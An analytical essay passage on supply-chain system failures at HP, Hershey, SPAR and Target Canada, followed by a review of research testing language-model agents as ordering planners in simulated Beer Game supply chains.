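Many reports give $400 million instead. eWeek's *HP Still Working Out Compaq Kinks* (2004), for example, attributes the server and storage group's entire revenue shortfall to the migration. But the company's results announcement (HP, 2004) lists the migration as one of three causes, alongside weak storage sales and problems with European resellers. According to CRN, Fiorina told analysts that the migration and storage pricing had contributed equally to 80% of the shortfall. Half of 80% of $400 million is $160 million, so the two figures agree once the other causes are excluded.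 The $160 million doesn't include HP's spending on air freight and other emergency measures.

The size of the backlog suggests that the trouble spread beyond the orders that stopped. CIO puts the division's annual revenue at about $7.5 billion, which roughly matches HP's worldwide sales of these servers. If the Americas accounted for 44% of that, as they did for HP as a whole, they brought in about $64 million a week, and the $120 million backlog was worth almost two weeks of sales. But the orders that stopped, a fifth of the total for six weeks, would have come to only 1.2 weeks of sales even if the staff had cleared none of them.

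The customised orders may have been larger than average, or other orders that had reached SAP safely may have been waiting for parts and factory time. Bouchard's explanation supports the second possibility. He told CIO that most of the damage came from "capacity issues, material issues and factory issues" after HP had discovered the software errors.

HP's financial results recovered fairly quickly. Its server and storage group lost $208 million in the quarter to July and made a $107 million profit in the next quarter (Burt, 2004, *HP Clears Obstacles; More Ahead*).

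### Hershey's full warehouses

HP had chosen its quietest quarter for the launch, but Hershey launched its new system in July 1999, as shops were beginning to order sweets for Halloween and Christmas. The software came from SAP (ERP), Manugistics (supply planning) and Siebel (customer records). Manufacturing AUTOMATION, a trade magazine, reports that the recommended installation time was 48 months. Hershey allowed 30 because it wanted to finish before the millennium bug could disable its old systems, and it shortened the testing to keep to that schedule.

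CFO reports that the $115 million project was already three months late when it went live everywhere at once. That would put the planned date in April, well before the rush, though Manufacturing AUTOMATION reports that the launch was planned for July. Either way, by the summer Hershey could not postpone the launch to a quieter time, because its busy season ran until Christmas and the deadline came a week later.

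In a letter to its stockholders, Hershey (2000) described the July launch as the final phase of the new system, so some parts must have been running already. But that phase changed customer service, warehousing and order fulfilment together. When software for three connected jobs changes on the same day, any of them could be the cause of a late delivery, and staff have no stable part of the process to check the others against.

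By mid-September, Hershey was still correcting faults in order processing and shipping. Its warehouses were filling up with undelivered sweets while Walmart and Kmart bought extra from its competitors, according to CFO magazine. Hershey said the delays were worse because years of growth had already left it short of shipping capacity.

One explanation is that the software had no location for some of the goods. In *hershey's back on track*, the blogger Anil Dash (2002), discussing an article in Baseline, wrote that the system was designed for stock sitting on neat pallets in a warehouse, but that stock wasn't always stored that way. If Dash is right, Hershey had the reverse of the wet-pallet problem, since its stock was good but the system couldn't find it. A planner would then order or make more of something the company already had.

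Hershey's sales fell by 12.4% in the third quarter. Manufacturing AUTOMATION also reports that the company could not process $100 million worth of orders, but this figure is less certain. In October 1999, a post to a mailing list for computer users summarised a local newspaper report and gave $100 million as the amount Hershey might lose in fourth-quarter sales (Paris, 1999). Later writers may have misreported this forecast as the value of undelivered orders.

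In a December statement, Hershey (1999) said its sales in shops had grown faster than the market during the Halloween season despite the shipping problems, so the common story that it missed Halloween is also too simple. Retailers' orders then slowed in December, which the company thought was partly a result of the earlier failures. This kind of loss is hard to measure during a cutover because it appears only after deliveries have improved.

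### SPAR's first distribution centre

SPAR Group supplies supermarkets in South Africa, most of them independently owned. In early 2023, it moved its distribution centre in KwaZulu-Natal to SAP software, and deliveries to shops in the province suffered. SPAR estimated that it lost about R1.6 billion in turnover in the financial year to September 2023, and it postponed the launch at its other centres.

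One of its large retailers, the Giannacopoulos Group, later sued SPAR for about R170 million over losses it attributed to the launch. That figure is an allegation, not a court's finding. It also measures something different from SPAR's estimate, because a shop owner can often buy from another wholesaler when SPAR fails to deliver. SPAR then loses the whole sale, while the shop may lose only the difference in price and the customers who found a shelf empty.

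Starting with one centre limited the damage to one region, which Hershey's approach could not do. HP's other precaution, storing servers for three weeks, is less useful to a grocery wholesaler because much of what a supermarket sells would spoil. SPAR therefore depended more on detecting faults quickly or having another way to supply the shops.

### Why returning gets harder every day

Companies usually prepare for a failed cutover by keeping the old system running alongside the new one, or by planning a rollback, which means returning to the old system and dealing with the orders already placed. Bouchard and Hanger told CIO that neither would have worked at HP. Hanger said that if both systems had been running, every order HP placed with a supplier would have been in both. HP would have had to record every delivery twice and reconcile the records. This is a good argument against processing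 the same orders in parallel, but it doesn't explain why HP couldn't have switched back to the old system.

Going back to the old system is hard mainly because business continues after the cutover. The chain of kitchen shops from the first section might move to a new ERP system and decide 20 days later to go back to the old one. On the day of the cutover, the old system listed about twenty purchase orders for a total of 2,000 filters. The supplier has since delivered all of them, and the new system has issued twenty others. If sales have been steady, the old system's total of 2,000 on order will still look right. But every purchase order behind that total is out of date, and deliveries will arrive with order numbers the old system never issued. If the chain had gone back after one day, only about one order in twenty would have been wrong.

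Staff can enter the missing orders by hand, but the work accumulates while new orders keep arriving. If a company sends 1,500 purchase orders a day and each takes three minutes to enter, every day since the cutover adds 75 hours of typing. After 20 days, that comes to 1,500 hours, not counting the time to enter sales, payments and stock counts.

Copying the data back automatically may be no easier. Before a cutover, programmers write and test a conversion from the old format to the new one. Going back to the old system requires a conversion in the opposite direction, and sometimes the information for it no longer exists. If the new system has merged a customer's two accounts, the combined balance doesn't show how much belonged to each. HP's prepared translation into SAP had failed for customised servers, so relying on a hurried translation back would have been risky.

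The connections to other companies change as well. Suppliers, hauliers and banks now exchange messages with the new system, and if the company has shut down the old links, it has to restore and test each one before going back. Returning to the old system therefore gets harder gradually. A company can no longer simply resume it once re-entering and converting data and restoring the links would take longer than repairing the new system.

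HP could probably have gone partly back to its old system in the first few days, if it had kept the old processing software ready to run. It was still using the old order-entry system, so it might have sent customised orders through the old process and left standard ones in SAP. Each order would then have been in only one system, which avoids Hanger's double entry, although orders in both systems would have competed for the same parts and factory time. It was probably too late for this by the fourth week, when the problems had lasted longer than HP had planned for.

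The three-week allowance may have made managers less likely to decide in time whether to return to the old system. If they expect three weeks of disruption, a growing backlog in the first week seems normal, and they have little reason to consider going back while they still can. Counting how many exceptions arrive each day and how many the staff clear would show within two or three days whether the backlog was going to shrink. Before the launch, a company can decide how far new exceptions may outnumber cleared ones and who can order a return to the old system.

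Hershey had less to gain from going back. It had hurried to replace its old systems before the millennium bug, so a return would have given it less than six months. It would also have had to restart scores of old programs together and then attempt a second cutover before January. Hershey kept the new system and fixed the remaining faults in early 2000. SPAR seemed better placed to go back, because its other distribution centres still used the old software and employed people who knew it. However, it would still have needed accurate stock counts and a way to transfer the open orders, because those centres had no record of what had happened in the KwaZulu-Natal warehouse since the launch.

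A planner that works on top of an ERP system should be easier to withdraw than the ERP system itself. The stock and order records stay in place, so a buyer or an older ordering rule can work from them the next morning. A company loses this advantage if it introduces both at once, because its fallback would depend on records that nobody trusts yet.

The combination is risky even if nobody wants to go back. When customers' orders get stuck before reaching the ERP system, a planner that learns from recorded orders lowers its demand forecast. Under the order-up-to rule, cutting the water-filter forecast from 100 a day to 88 would stop the planner's orders for almost three days. Once staff release the delayed orders, recorded demand surges and the planner buys too much. A company changing its ERP system would do better to hold the planner's forecasts steady until the new system records as many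 orders as customers place.

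## Target Canada: bad data and a switch used to hide shortages

Within months of opening in Canada in 2013, the American discount chain Target had empty shelves in its new stores and overflowing warehouses. Canadian grocery chains had struggled to move their product records into SAP's ERP software. Target had no old system to convert, so it expected to avoid their trouble by entering everything from scratch.

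Target began its expansion into Canada in 2011 by buying the store leases of Zellers, a Canadian discount chain, and planned to open 124 stores by the end of 2013. Adapting its American systems to the Canadian dollar and to French would have taken too long, so Target bought SAP's software and connected it to separate programs for replenishment and for running the warehouses. It allowed about two years for this, although Loblaws, a Canadian grocer, had needed at least five.

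Joe Castaldo reconstructed the case in *The Last Days of Target*, written for the magazine Canadian Business, from interviews with close to 30 former employees. Most spoke anonymously, so readers can't judge who had a reason to blame whom. Their accounts also conflict on some points. Target declined to comment on specific issues. Court papers and executives' public statements support the outline of his account, but much of the detail below rests on his interviews.

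Accenture, the consulting firm that led the SAP installation, told Castaldo that its work had been successful and that an independent review had found "no Accenture connection with the issues you refer to". That could be true, because software can work as designed and still be given bad product data. But Castaldo does not establish who decided to launch without automatic checks on that data.

### How one wrong number reached the shelf

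Before Target could order a product, its staff had to enter dozens of details about it in SAP, including the manufacturer, bar code, dimensions and number in a case. They had to do this for about 75,000 products on a rigid schedule. Young merchandising assistants with a few weeks of training did much of this work, collecting the details from suppliers. A former employee said that "nobody told them it had to be right". The system could not warn them about mistakes.

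In 2012, when the first overseas orders stalled, a team investigated. It found inches instead of centimetres, dimensions in the wrong order, wrong currencies and missing information. The team judged that the data was accurate about 30% of the time, compared with 98% to 99% in the United States.

Castaldo does not say whether the 30% counts single entries or whole products. If each product has 50 entries and each entry has a 97.6% chance of being right, about 30% of products will have no errors. In that case, if the American figure counts single entries, the two countries' data would be almost equally accurate. The range of errors the team found suggests a much wider gap, but the percentages alone can't confirm this. A company preparing for an autonomous planner should measure the share of products with no errors, since one wrong entry can stop a shipment.

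If an assistant enters a box's three dimensions in inches where SAP expects centimetres, SAP records about a sixteenth of the real volume, and the planned load won't fit into its shipping container. Castaldo reports that overseas products did not fit as expected.

In the stores, the replenishment software used the dimensions of each product and shelf to calculate when staff should bring out more stock. Suppose a shelf 120 centimetres wide holds one row of six blenders, in boxes 20 centimetres wide and 40 tall. If somebody has swapped the width and height, the software calculates that the shelf holds only three boxes, so it counts a half-empty shelf as full and nobody refills it. If somebody has entered the width in inches, as 8, the software calculates that 15 boxes fit and keeps requesting nine more than the shelf can hold.

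Mismatched case quantities also held up deliveries. In Castaldo's example, an employee orders 1,000 toothbrushes and records that they will come in ten boxes of 100, but the supplier sends four boxes of 250. Staff can't process the delivery because the warehouse software has no matching shipment, so they put it in a "problem area". Two former warehouse employees told Reuters about similar errors, such as boxes that held 12 shirts when the computer system listed 24, according to the trade publication SCDigest.

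If staff set that box of shirts aside, the company owns shirts that no store can sell. If they accept it at the recorded quantity, the system shows 12 shirts that don't exist, and a planner will order too few, as with the wet pallet of water filters. As long as the toothbrushes in the problem area count as on order, an order-up-to rule will not replace them, and the stores go without. If a buyer cancels the overdue order, the rule triggers an order for another 1,000, even though the warehouse already has the first 1,000.

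Some warehouse workers became so desperate to move goods that they cut open crates and added boxes until the contents matched the record. This released one shipment but left the record wrong for the next one.

Target tried to correct the data before it opened. In the autumn of 2012 it had its merchandising staff stop their normal work for a "data week" and check every entry with suppliers. A buyer might have 1,500 products with 50 to 80 entries each, which left less than two seconds per entry in a 40-hour week. Some staff worked past midnight, and the work took two weeks because employees in India had to load the corrections into SAP. This removed the worst errors, but individual departments were still holding data drives the following year.

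A misunderstanding about delivery dates lasted until 2014. A former employee told Castaldo that Target gave suppliers the date goods should reach its warehouse, but some large suppliers took it as the date to ship them. Other sources said the effect was limited. Where it happened, Target's planned lead time left out the travel time, so every delivery that the supplier shipped on time reached Target late.

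### Ordering without a sales history

Target had bought forecasting and replenishment software from JDA. The software needed years of sales history to produce useful forecasts, and Target had none in Canada, so its buyers used projections from the American head office. According to someone who knew the process, the projections treated the Canadian stores like established American ones, even in out-of-the-way places, although new stores would have to win customers from rivals. Some buyers also asked suppliers, who predicted that Target would sell twice as much as Zellers.

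One former employee described the reasoning as backwards. Once the company had committed to 124 locations, it felt it had "to assume sales will be good", so it based the forecast on the decision that the forecast should have helped to test.

This kind of optimism costs more when lead times are long, because the company orders more surplus stock. Suppose a product takes 90 days to arrive and sells 100 units a day, but the forecast is 200. With a daily review, the order-up-to level covers 91 days of sales, so the company orders 9,100 units too many before it has sold any. Castaldo reports that Target's surplus arrived at the warehouses all at once and caused a severe bottleneck.

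Bypassing the JDA forecasts was reasonable, since a model with no relevant data is of little use, but what Target replaced them with was weak. Target could have used Zellers' old sales to build a cautious scenario, and placed smaller first orders for goods with short lead times. A modern learned model would not necessarily have done better. Without Canadian data, it might have applied patterns from American stores and repeated head office's assumption.

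### Three test stores that could not stop the launch

In February 2013, about a dozen senior employees met Tony Fisher, Target Canada's president, to judge whether the company was ready to open. Two expressed strong doubts about the timetable, but neither openly asked for a delay. One former employee said nobody wanted to be the person to call it a disaster. The rest of the group were confident they could solve the problems, and the company kept to its schedule.

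Target opened three test stores in Ontario on 5 March and said it would use them to "determine operational readiness" before it opened 21 more that month. This left less than four weeks to find faults, correct them and check the corrections, even though one pass through the product data had taken two weeks.

The test immediately showed that automatic replenishment was unreliable, and Fisher switched it off. Staff then walked the floor and checked each shelf, which was slow and produced its own errors. This was a sensible fallback for three stores, but Target had opened many more by the time it switched the system back on later that year.

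Target was struggling to get goods out of its warehouses, which should have raised doubts about its more flattering explanation for the gaps. It told reporters that demand had overwhelmed it, because more people had come early on than it expected. If customers had simply been buying faster than planned, warehouse stock would have run down too.

Former employees told Castaldo that Target could not delay opening because, under its leases, it would have to pay rent on closed stores and would leave shopping centres without their main tenant. According to Target Canada's *Factum of the Applicants* (2015), its submission to the bankruptcy court, the leases generally ran for five to ten years, and the American parent had guaranteed many of them.

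Target's leases explain the pressure to open stores better than they justify the decision to open them. Target owed rent whether or not a store opened, so the rent was no reason to open one. A delay would have cost the company whatever the store could earn in the meantime, but Target expected new stores to lose money until the end of their first full year. Landlords might have demanded compensation, and idle staff would have needed wages. But Target could clearly tolerate some unopened stores, because seven of its leased stores had still not opened by January 2015, according to the *Pre-Filing Report of the Proposed Monitor* (2015) by Alvarez & Marsal, the firm chosen to oversee Target Canada's closure.

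Reluctance to speak up may have mattered as much as the leases. Fisher would have had to take the bad news to Gregg Steinhafel, the chief executive who had made the property deal. One former employee said that in later status meetings everyone knew the company should stop opening stores, but nobody wanted to be the one who halted the Canadian venture.

Marc Wulfraat, a logistics consultant quoted by Canada's Trade Commissioner Service, recommends a "phased approach" for such an expansion. Target's plan was nominally phased, with three stores opening first, then 21, then the rest. But it set no condition for moving from one phase to the next, so the launch continued unless somebody volunteered to stop it. Target could have decided in advance, for example, to open no more stores until staff could find 95% of the products that the system showed as in stock. Anyone who wanted to continue after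 a bad result would then have had to argue for it.

### The switch that improved the figures

During 2013, head office often saw products listed as in stock when store staff could not find them. Bad data caused some of these mismatches, and in 2014 a small group of employees discovered another cause.

The replenishment system had a feature that sent warehouses an instruction to ship more of a product when a store ran out. The business analysts who ran this feature were mostly young and inexperienced. Managers judged them by the percentage of their products in stock, and a vice-president would call to demand an explanation if the figure was low. Some analysts learned that if they switched replenishment off for a product, the system stopped reporting it as out of stock.

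Suppose an analyst looks after 200 products and a store has run out of 50 of them. The true in-stock figure is 75%. The analyst then switches off replenishment for 40 of the missing products. If the system drops those 40 from the calculation, 150 of the remaining 160 products are in stock, and the figure rises to 94%. Customers still find only 150 products on the shelves, and the 40 are now less likely to be restocked because the warehouse no longer receives requests to send them.

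A former employee told Castaldo that the analysts had gamed the system but didn't really understand the implications. Two people involved in the discovery thought human error might have played a part. Inexperience probably made the problem worse, though experienced staff would have faced a similar temptation. Mislabelled cases and crowded warehouses lowered the figure, and an analyst had little control over either but could raise the figure with the switch.

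The design flaw was that one control changed both what the software did and what managers could see of the results. Fisher switched off replenishment in the test stores openly and had staff check the shelves instead. But an analyst who switched it off for one product hid the shortage that should have prompted someone to check.

### Repairing the controls

Mark Schindele, who replaced Fisher in 2014, ordered staff to activate the function fully. The company then saw for the first time how low its in-stock percentages were. In the example above, the figure would fall from 94% to 75% overnight without any shelf becoming emptier. Managers need to expect such a drop, because punishing the analysts for it would recreate the original incentive to hide shortages.

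A team then built a tool that reported when replenishment was on or off and whether there was a legitimate reason, such as a seasonal product the store no longer wanted. Target also removed the analysts' access to the switch for some products.

If a planner starts ordering 10,000 units instead of 100, the first person to notice should be able to stop it. Restricting access to the switch could prevent that, but logging its use would not. A company could let many employees use an emergency switch and remove the reward for misusing it, for instance by counting every switched-off product as out of stock until a second person accepts the reason. Someone who isn't judged on the stock figures should also check a sample of shelves. In 2014, Target physically counted the stock in every store and used the results to reset its systems, as it announced that August (Target, 2014).

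Separately, in 2014 the company finally installed automatic checks on new product data, which its American systems already had. If a bar code was one digit short, the purchase order could not proceed until somebody corrected the code. Such checks catch incomplete or impossible entries but can miss plausible errors. A case of 100 toothbrushes is as plausible as a case of 250, so somebody has to compare the record with an actual delivery.

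By then, Target also had a year of Canadian sales to forecast from, but those sales came from stores with gaps on their shelves. If a product is missing for half the year, its recorded sales may be only half of what customers wanted, and a forecast based on them will be too low. Correcting for this requires knowing when the shelf was empty, and the analysts' use of the switch had hidden that information.

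### How much of the loss came from planning

By late 2014 the stores were much better stocked, which helps separate the planning failures from Target's other problems. Brian Cornell, who had replaced Steinhafel, visited stores in Ontario and Quebec on the weekend before Christmas. A source told Reuters, in a report carried by Lincoln Daily News, that the stores had never looked better but "there weren't enough people there". On 15 January 2015 Target announced it would leave Canada. Cornell told investors he saw no profit there before 2021, according to Insider Monkey's *Target Corporation (TGT)’s Earnings Conference Call Transcript*.

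Shoppers also had reasons to stay away that no planner could have fixed. In its court submission, Target Canada blamed the supply chain, but also the scale of the expansion, its prices and product mix, and the lack of an online store. Fortune (2014) reported that John Mulligan, the finance chief, admitted that the Canadian stores carried only part of the American range, which annoyed customers who knew the full range from trips across the border. Wahba (2015), in *Why Target failed in Canada*, also mentions dreary locations.

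The accounts do not show how much each cause contributed to Target Canada's losses. The company projected total pre-tax losses of more than C$2.5 billion by the end of January 2015, more than triple its original expectation. The unexpected loss from all causes would therefore be about C$1.7 billion or more. The C$7 billion often cited in accounts of the case is the amount Target invested in the expansion, so it is an even worse measure of the cost of poor planning.

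Target Canada made its largest quarterly operating loss, US$329 million, in the last quarter of the 2013 financial year, according to Alvarez & Marsal. Markdowns on surplus stock had added to that year's losses. In the quarter to 1 November 2014, when the supply chain was working better, the loss was still US$211 million. The comparison is rough because the quarters cover different seasons and the repairs were incomplete, but better planning alone was evidently not going to make the business profitable soon.

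That comparison may still understate the damage from the empty shelves. Customers who had found nothing to buy in 2013 had little reason to return a year later. Mulligan recognised this in August 2014, when he said of Canadian consumers, "We only get one more chance". Some of the people missing from the well-stocked stores that Cornell visited may have stayed away because they disliked the prices, and others because they remembered the empty shelves.

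## Language-model agents in a simulated supply chain

The replenishment software at Target Canada made poor decisions from poor data, and it would have made the same decisions if given the same data again. A language-model agent may make different decisions each time, because language models generate their answers partly by chance. A company that wants to use such an agent needs to know how good its orders are on average and how bad they sometimes get.

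In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) report that language-model agents ran a small simulated supply chain at up to 80% lower cost than teams of students. However, the same agents, facing the same customers, sometimes incurred twice their usual cost. The evidence for these high-cost runs is stronger than the evidence that the agents outperformed the students.

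### Four players and a three-week delay

The simulation is a version of the Beer Game, a classroom exercise that Jay Forrester developed in the 1950s to explain production swings at General Electric. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a supply chain. Each week, the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next player up the chain, and the factory decides how many to make. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes another two weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs a player 0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs 1.00. The players all want the lowest total cost, but they can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

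Customers want 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 cases a week from then on. Human players usually turn this single increase into large swings in orders, known as the bullwhip effect. A player whose stock is running out orders more, forgets the cases already on their way, and orders more again, and then all the cases arrive together.

Long and colleagues put a language model in each of the four roles. Every week, a program showed each agent its stock, its unfilled orders, the order it had just received, and its own last order and delivery. It also listed the costs and delays, and prompted the agent for an order quantity. The researchers ran the game 30 times for each set-up, with the same customers and the same instructions.

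*When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier Harvard Business Review article by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, reports that Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 did not give their decision in the required format in more than 25% of cases. A company would have to decide in advance what its ordering system should do when it receives no valid quantity, because sending no order and repeating last week's order have very different results.

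### Good averages and bad runs

In the 20-week game used for the comparison with students, the student teams had an average cost of 3,207, while agents running on Qwen-3 4B, a small model, averaged 728. The agents' average fell to 652 when the researchers capped their spending and showed them current customer demand, which is the 80% reduction relative to the students. The earlier article gave 67%, the result for Llama 4 Maverick with the same two aids, and the abstract of the 2026 paper still uses that figure. The paper's detailed results list the best model as "Qwen2.5 3B Instruct" rather than Qwen-3 4B, so it is unclear which model achieved the 80% reduction.

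To study reliability, the researchers used a 25-week game, which gives errors more time to build up. These are the results for agents with no aids:

| Model | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

For both GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick, the worst of 30 runs cost 2.2 times the model's average. If a company used one of these models to plan 3,000 products, and the products behaved like these runs, it should expect about 100 of them to do at least as badly as the worst run.

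Older models did much worse in the 20-week game, where GPT-4o mini averaged 7,093 and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 11,743. This supports the conclusion by Long and colleagues that model capability matters most. But general capability is a poor guide to which recent model will order well, since Qwen-3 4B easily beat the far larger Llama 4 Maverick. A company would have to test each candidate on its own ordering task.

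A company would also have to test each model many times. When *Can GenAI agents manage a supply chain?* (Simchi-Levi, 2025) announced a public version of the simulator, a reader, Warren Hearnes, ran one game with each of three models. He saw less improvement from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5 mini than from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1 mini. In the paper, however, GPT-5 mini cuts the cost by 70%, and the two older models have exactly the same average, which looks like a copying error. Hearnes had switched information sharing on, which may explain part of the difference. But when costs vary by 45% from run to run, one game per model is too few to confirm or contradict the paper's results.

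### Agent bullwhip

If the agents followed a fixed rule, the factory's order in week 15 would be the same in all 30 runs. Long and colleagues measure how much it varies instead. They speak of "agent bullwhip" when this run-to-run variance grows from one player to the next one up the chain, or from one week to the next for the same player, although customer demand is identical in every run. For two neighbouring players in a given week, they calculate a ratio:

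variance ratio = run-to-run variance of the supplier's order ÷ run-to-run variance of its customer's order

Suppose that in week 15 of four runs, the retailer orders 7, 8, 8 and 9 cases, and the wholesaler orders 5, 8, 8 and 11. Both average 8. The variance is 0.5 for the retailer and 4.5 for the wholesaler, so the ratio of the wholesaler's variance to the retailer's is 9. Any ratio above 1 counts as agent bullwhip.

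The researchers found this pattern even with Qwen-3 4B, the steadiest of the three models in the table above. Its orders hardly varied at the retailer, varied more at the wholesaler, and varied most at the distributor and the factory. The variation also increased over the weeks. An agent that orders 10 cases too many in week 6 has 10 extra cases in week 9 and has to account for them in its later orders, so a difference of a few cases between two runs early on grows over time.

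A company can observe this drift only in a simulator or after it has let the planner place real orders. In a shadow run, the stock the planner sees each morning results from someone else's decisions, so the planner's early mistakes never affect what it sees later.

Orders can vary because customers behave differently or because the agent decides differently. Long and colleagues separate the two with a standard result in statistics, the law of total variance:

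total variance = variance of the average orders across demand patterns + average variance within each demand pattern

Suppose demand is equally likely to stay at 4 or rise to 8. When it stays at 4, the factory orders 2 cases in half of the runs and 6 in the other half, an average of 4. When it rises, the factory orders 6 or 18 equally often, an average of 12. The variance of these two averages, 16, is the demand-driven part of the variance in orders. The variances within the two demand patterns are 4 and 36, and their average, 20, is the decision-driven part. The two parts add up to 36, the variance of all the orders. Even a perfect demand forecast would not remove the decision-driven part, because the agent orders different amounts in the same circumstances.

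To isolate the variation caused by decisions, the researchers ran the game with demand fixed at 4 cases a week. An ordinary order-up-to rule with a fixed target would order 4 cases every week. The agents' orders still varied, most of all upstream and in the later weeks.

Long and colleagues explain the growth with a mathematical model in which each player uses an order-up-to rule but makes small random errors in setting the target. If a player sets its target 3 cases too high this week, it orders 3 extra. Next week it returns to the normal target and orders 3 too few. One error has disturbed two orders, and the supplier treats both as changes in demand. At each step up the chain, the variance of the incoming orders grows by an average factor of

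Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

Here θ is the number of weeks of demand the target covers, and λ is the weight the forecast gives to the latest order. With a target of four weeks and a weight of 0.1, Γ is about 1.97, so the variance nearly doubles at each step. Each player also adds its own errors. If those errors are equally large for all four players, the variance of the factory's orders is at least 14 times that of the retailer's.

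The model allows negative orders and assumes that errors are independent. Long and colleagues acknowledge that language models may not make decisions this way. The mathematics would also apply to four people who set their targets by guessing. It therefore explains why inconsistent ordering is expensive in a long chain, but does not show that language models are especially prone to it.

### Why taking a vote did not help

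When a model gives inconsistent answers, the usual remedy is to ask it several times and take the most common answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 answers for each order and then with 100. The spread between runs remained large, and extreme orders still occurred. Taking the median instead gave similar results.

Random errors should mostly cancel out over 100 answers. The researchers conclude that the models have no stable ordering policy and make systematic mistakes, such as overreacting to unfilled orders or ignoring beer that is already on its way, so more answers repeat the same mistake.

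A systematic mistake would explain high costs better than it would explain variation between runs, because an agent that always made the same mistake would be consistent. A divided vote could explain the variation. Suppose that in some situation half of the model's answers are 8 cases and half are 20. Taking the majority or the median of 100 answers is then close to a coin toss. Once two runs have different stock levels, the agents are also responding to different situations, and more voting does not make the runs converge. The paper does not show how the votes split, so this is only a possible explanation.

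Letting several copies of a model discuss the order is no more dependable. In *EnterpriseBench*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested nine ways of organising an agent that played the retailer, while fixed formulas ran the rest of the chain. Cooperative discussion had the lowest cost of the nine with DeepSeek-V3 (about 19,400) but the highest with GPT-4.1 (about 54,700). Their main results do not report how much costs varied across repeated games, so chance may have contributed to this reversal. They warn against treating such scores as evidence that agents are ready for autonomous use in high-stakes decisions.

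### Spending caps, shared data and wording

Three simpler changes had large effects on average cost in the 20-week game: limiting each agent's spending, telling all four players what customers were buying that week, and rewording the objective. The figures below come from the costs Long and colleagues report.

| Change | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen-3 4B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
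| Spending cap | −25% | −41% | −3% | −39% |
| Current customer demand | −18% | −25% | −7% | −38% |
| Reworded objective | +22% | −15% | +70% | −44% |

The cap was a guardrail that limited spending over the whole game to twice the total customer demand. It works by blocking the very large panic orders that an agent places when it runs out of stock and its customers are waiting. In the 25-week game, it cut the average cost of Qwen-3 4B by 22% and the cost of its worst run by 45%. It also made results more consistent, reducing the standard deviation from 26% of the average cost to 12%.

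But the researchers could set the cap well because they knew demand in advance. Customers want 184 cases over 25 weeks, so the cap allows each agent twice that, or 368, assuming each case uses one unit of budget. A company that expected demand to stay at 4 cases a week would have forecast 100 and set the cap at 200, which would have left very little room to rebuild stock after demand doubled. If demand had tripled, that lower cap would have caused shortages.

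A cap on total spending also doesn't control when an agent spends. An agent could spend its entire budget in week 6 on beer for the next 46 weeks and then be unable to order anything else. Companies that use such a cap should also limit the size of each order, and have somebody review both limits when demand changes.

Sharing more data did not always help. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of how much demand varied cut GPT-4o mini's cost by 69%, but the more capable models did worse than with the current week's demand alone. Data on stock and incoming beer helped little and often made the order swings worse, which is odd because an order-up-to rule needs both.

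Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, found the opposite for stock figures. They ran 32 Beer Games for each set-up, using DeepSeek and GPT models and random demand between 0 and 8 cases. When the players could see each other's stock and unfilled orders, the variance of orders fell in all four groups. The largest fall in the median was from 18.7 to 11.1 and the smallest from 23.1 to 20.7. Jiang and colleagues measured orders while Long and colleagues mainly measured costs, and the models and demand also differed. It is safest to assume that a company can't predict how extra data will affect an agent's orders without testing it.

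Long and colleagues changed the objective from "minimize total costs" to "minimize the weighted average of backlog and holding costs", and describe the effect on the advanced models as negligible. But in their own figures, costs rose by 22% with GPT-5 mini and by 70% with Qwen-3 4B. Some of that increase may be chance, but a company should still treat any change in an agent's instructions as a new version of the planner and test it again before it goes live.

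More careful work on instructions can improve performance, at least for older models. In *Socratic Iterative Reasoning*, Boussioux, Chen and colleagues (2025) used structured human guidance to find better instructions for GPT-4o. Its orders in the Beer Game then varied less and its costs fell, especially for the distributor and the manufacturer.

### Training a model on simulated games

Long and colleagues also changed the model itself. They let Qwen-3 4B play many simulated games and adjusted it after each batch, so that decisions which had led to low costs became more likely. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, scores each result against the others in its batch:

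score = (reward − average reward of the batch) ÷ standard deviation of the batch

The reward is the negative of the cost, and each game is scored by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the average. If four games cost 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,400, the average cost is 1,100 and the standard deviation is about 187, so the cheapest game scores +1.07 and the most expensive −1.60. In the version that worked best, the researchers calculated scores separately for each player and week, and counted only the costs from that week onward, because an order placed in week 5 can't affect the costs of week 4.

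After training, the average cost in the 25-week game fell from 1,585 to 952, and the worst of 30 runs fell from 2,847 to 1,353. The standard deviation fell to 13% of the average. No order exceeded 100 cases, which is a big improvement, but 100 cases is still more than twelve weeks of demand.

The spending cap had achieved almost the same consistency without training. Calculated from the reported percentages, the untrained model's average cost with a cap was about 1,240, and its worst run cost about 1,570. Training reduced costs further, but it requires access to the model's internals, which OpenAI doesn't give for its GPT models. Adding the cap to the trained model brought only a small further gain.

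The researchers then trained four separate models, one for each player, on that player's own costs. These models performed worse than untrained ones. The researchers conclude that agents have to learn from the costs of the whole chain, which would be a serious obstacle for companies that don't share their accounts. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because in the successful version each decision also earned a reward based on the player's own costs. The clearest remaining difference is that the successful version pooled the experience of all four players in one model. A company that simulated its suppliers and customers might be able to pool experience this way without seeing their real accounts.

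The trained model has also been tested only narrowly. In the training games, demand varied randomly around an average that stayed the same throughout each game. The test added one upward step in demand, which the model handled well. Neither the training nor the test included a collapse in orders like the one at Cisco.

### Are students a fair comparison?

Long and colleagues describe their agents as rivalling "human experts". The humans were more than 100 Georgia Tech students, identified as undergraduates in the earlier article, who played in teams of four to eight. They are a reasonable benchmark for the Beer Game, which teachers use because intelligent people play it badly, but they don't represent professional buyers, who have ordering software and know their products.

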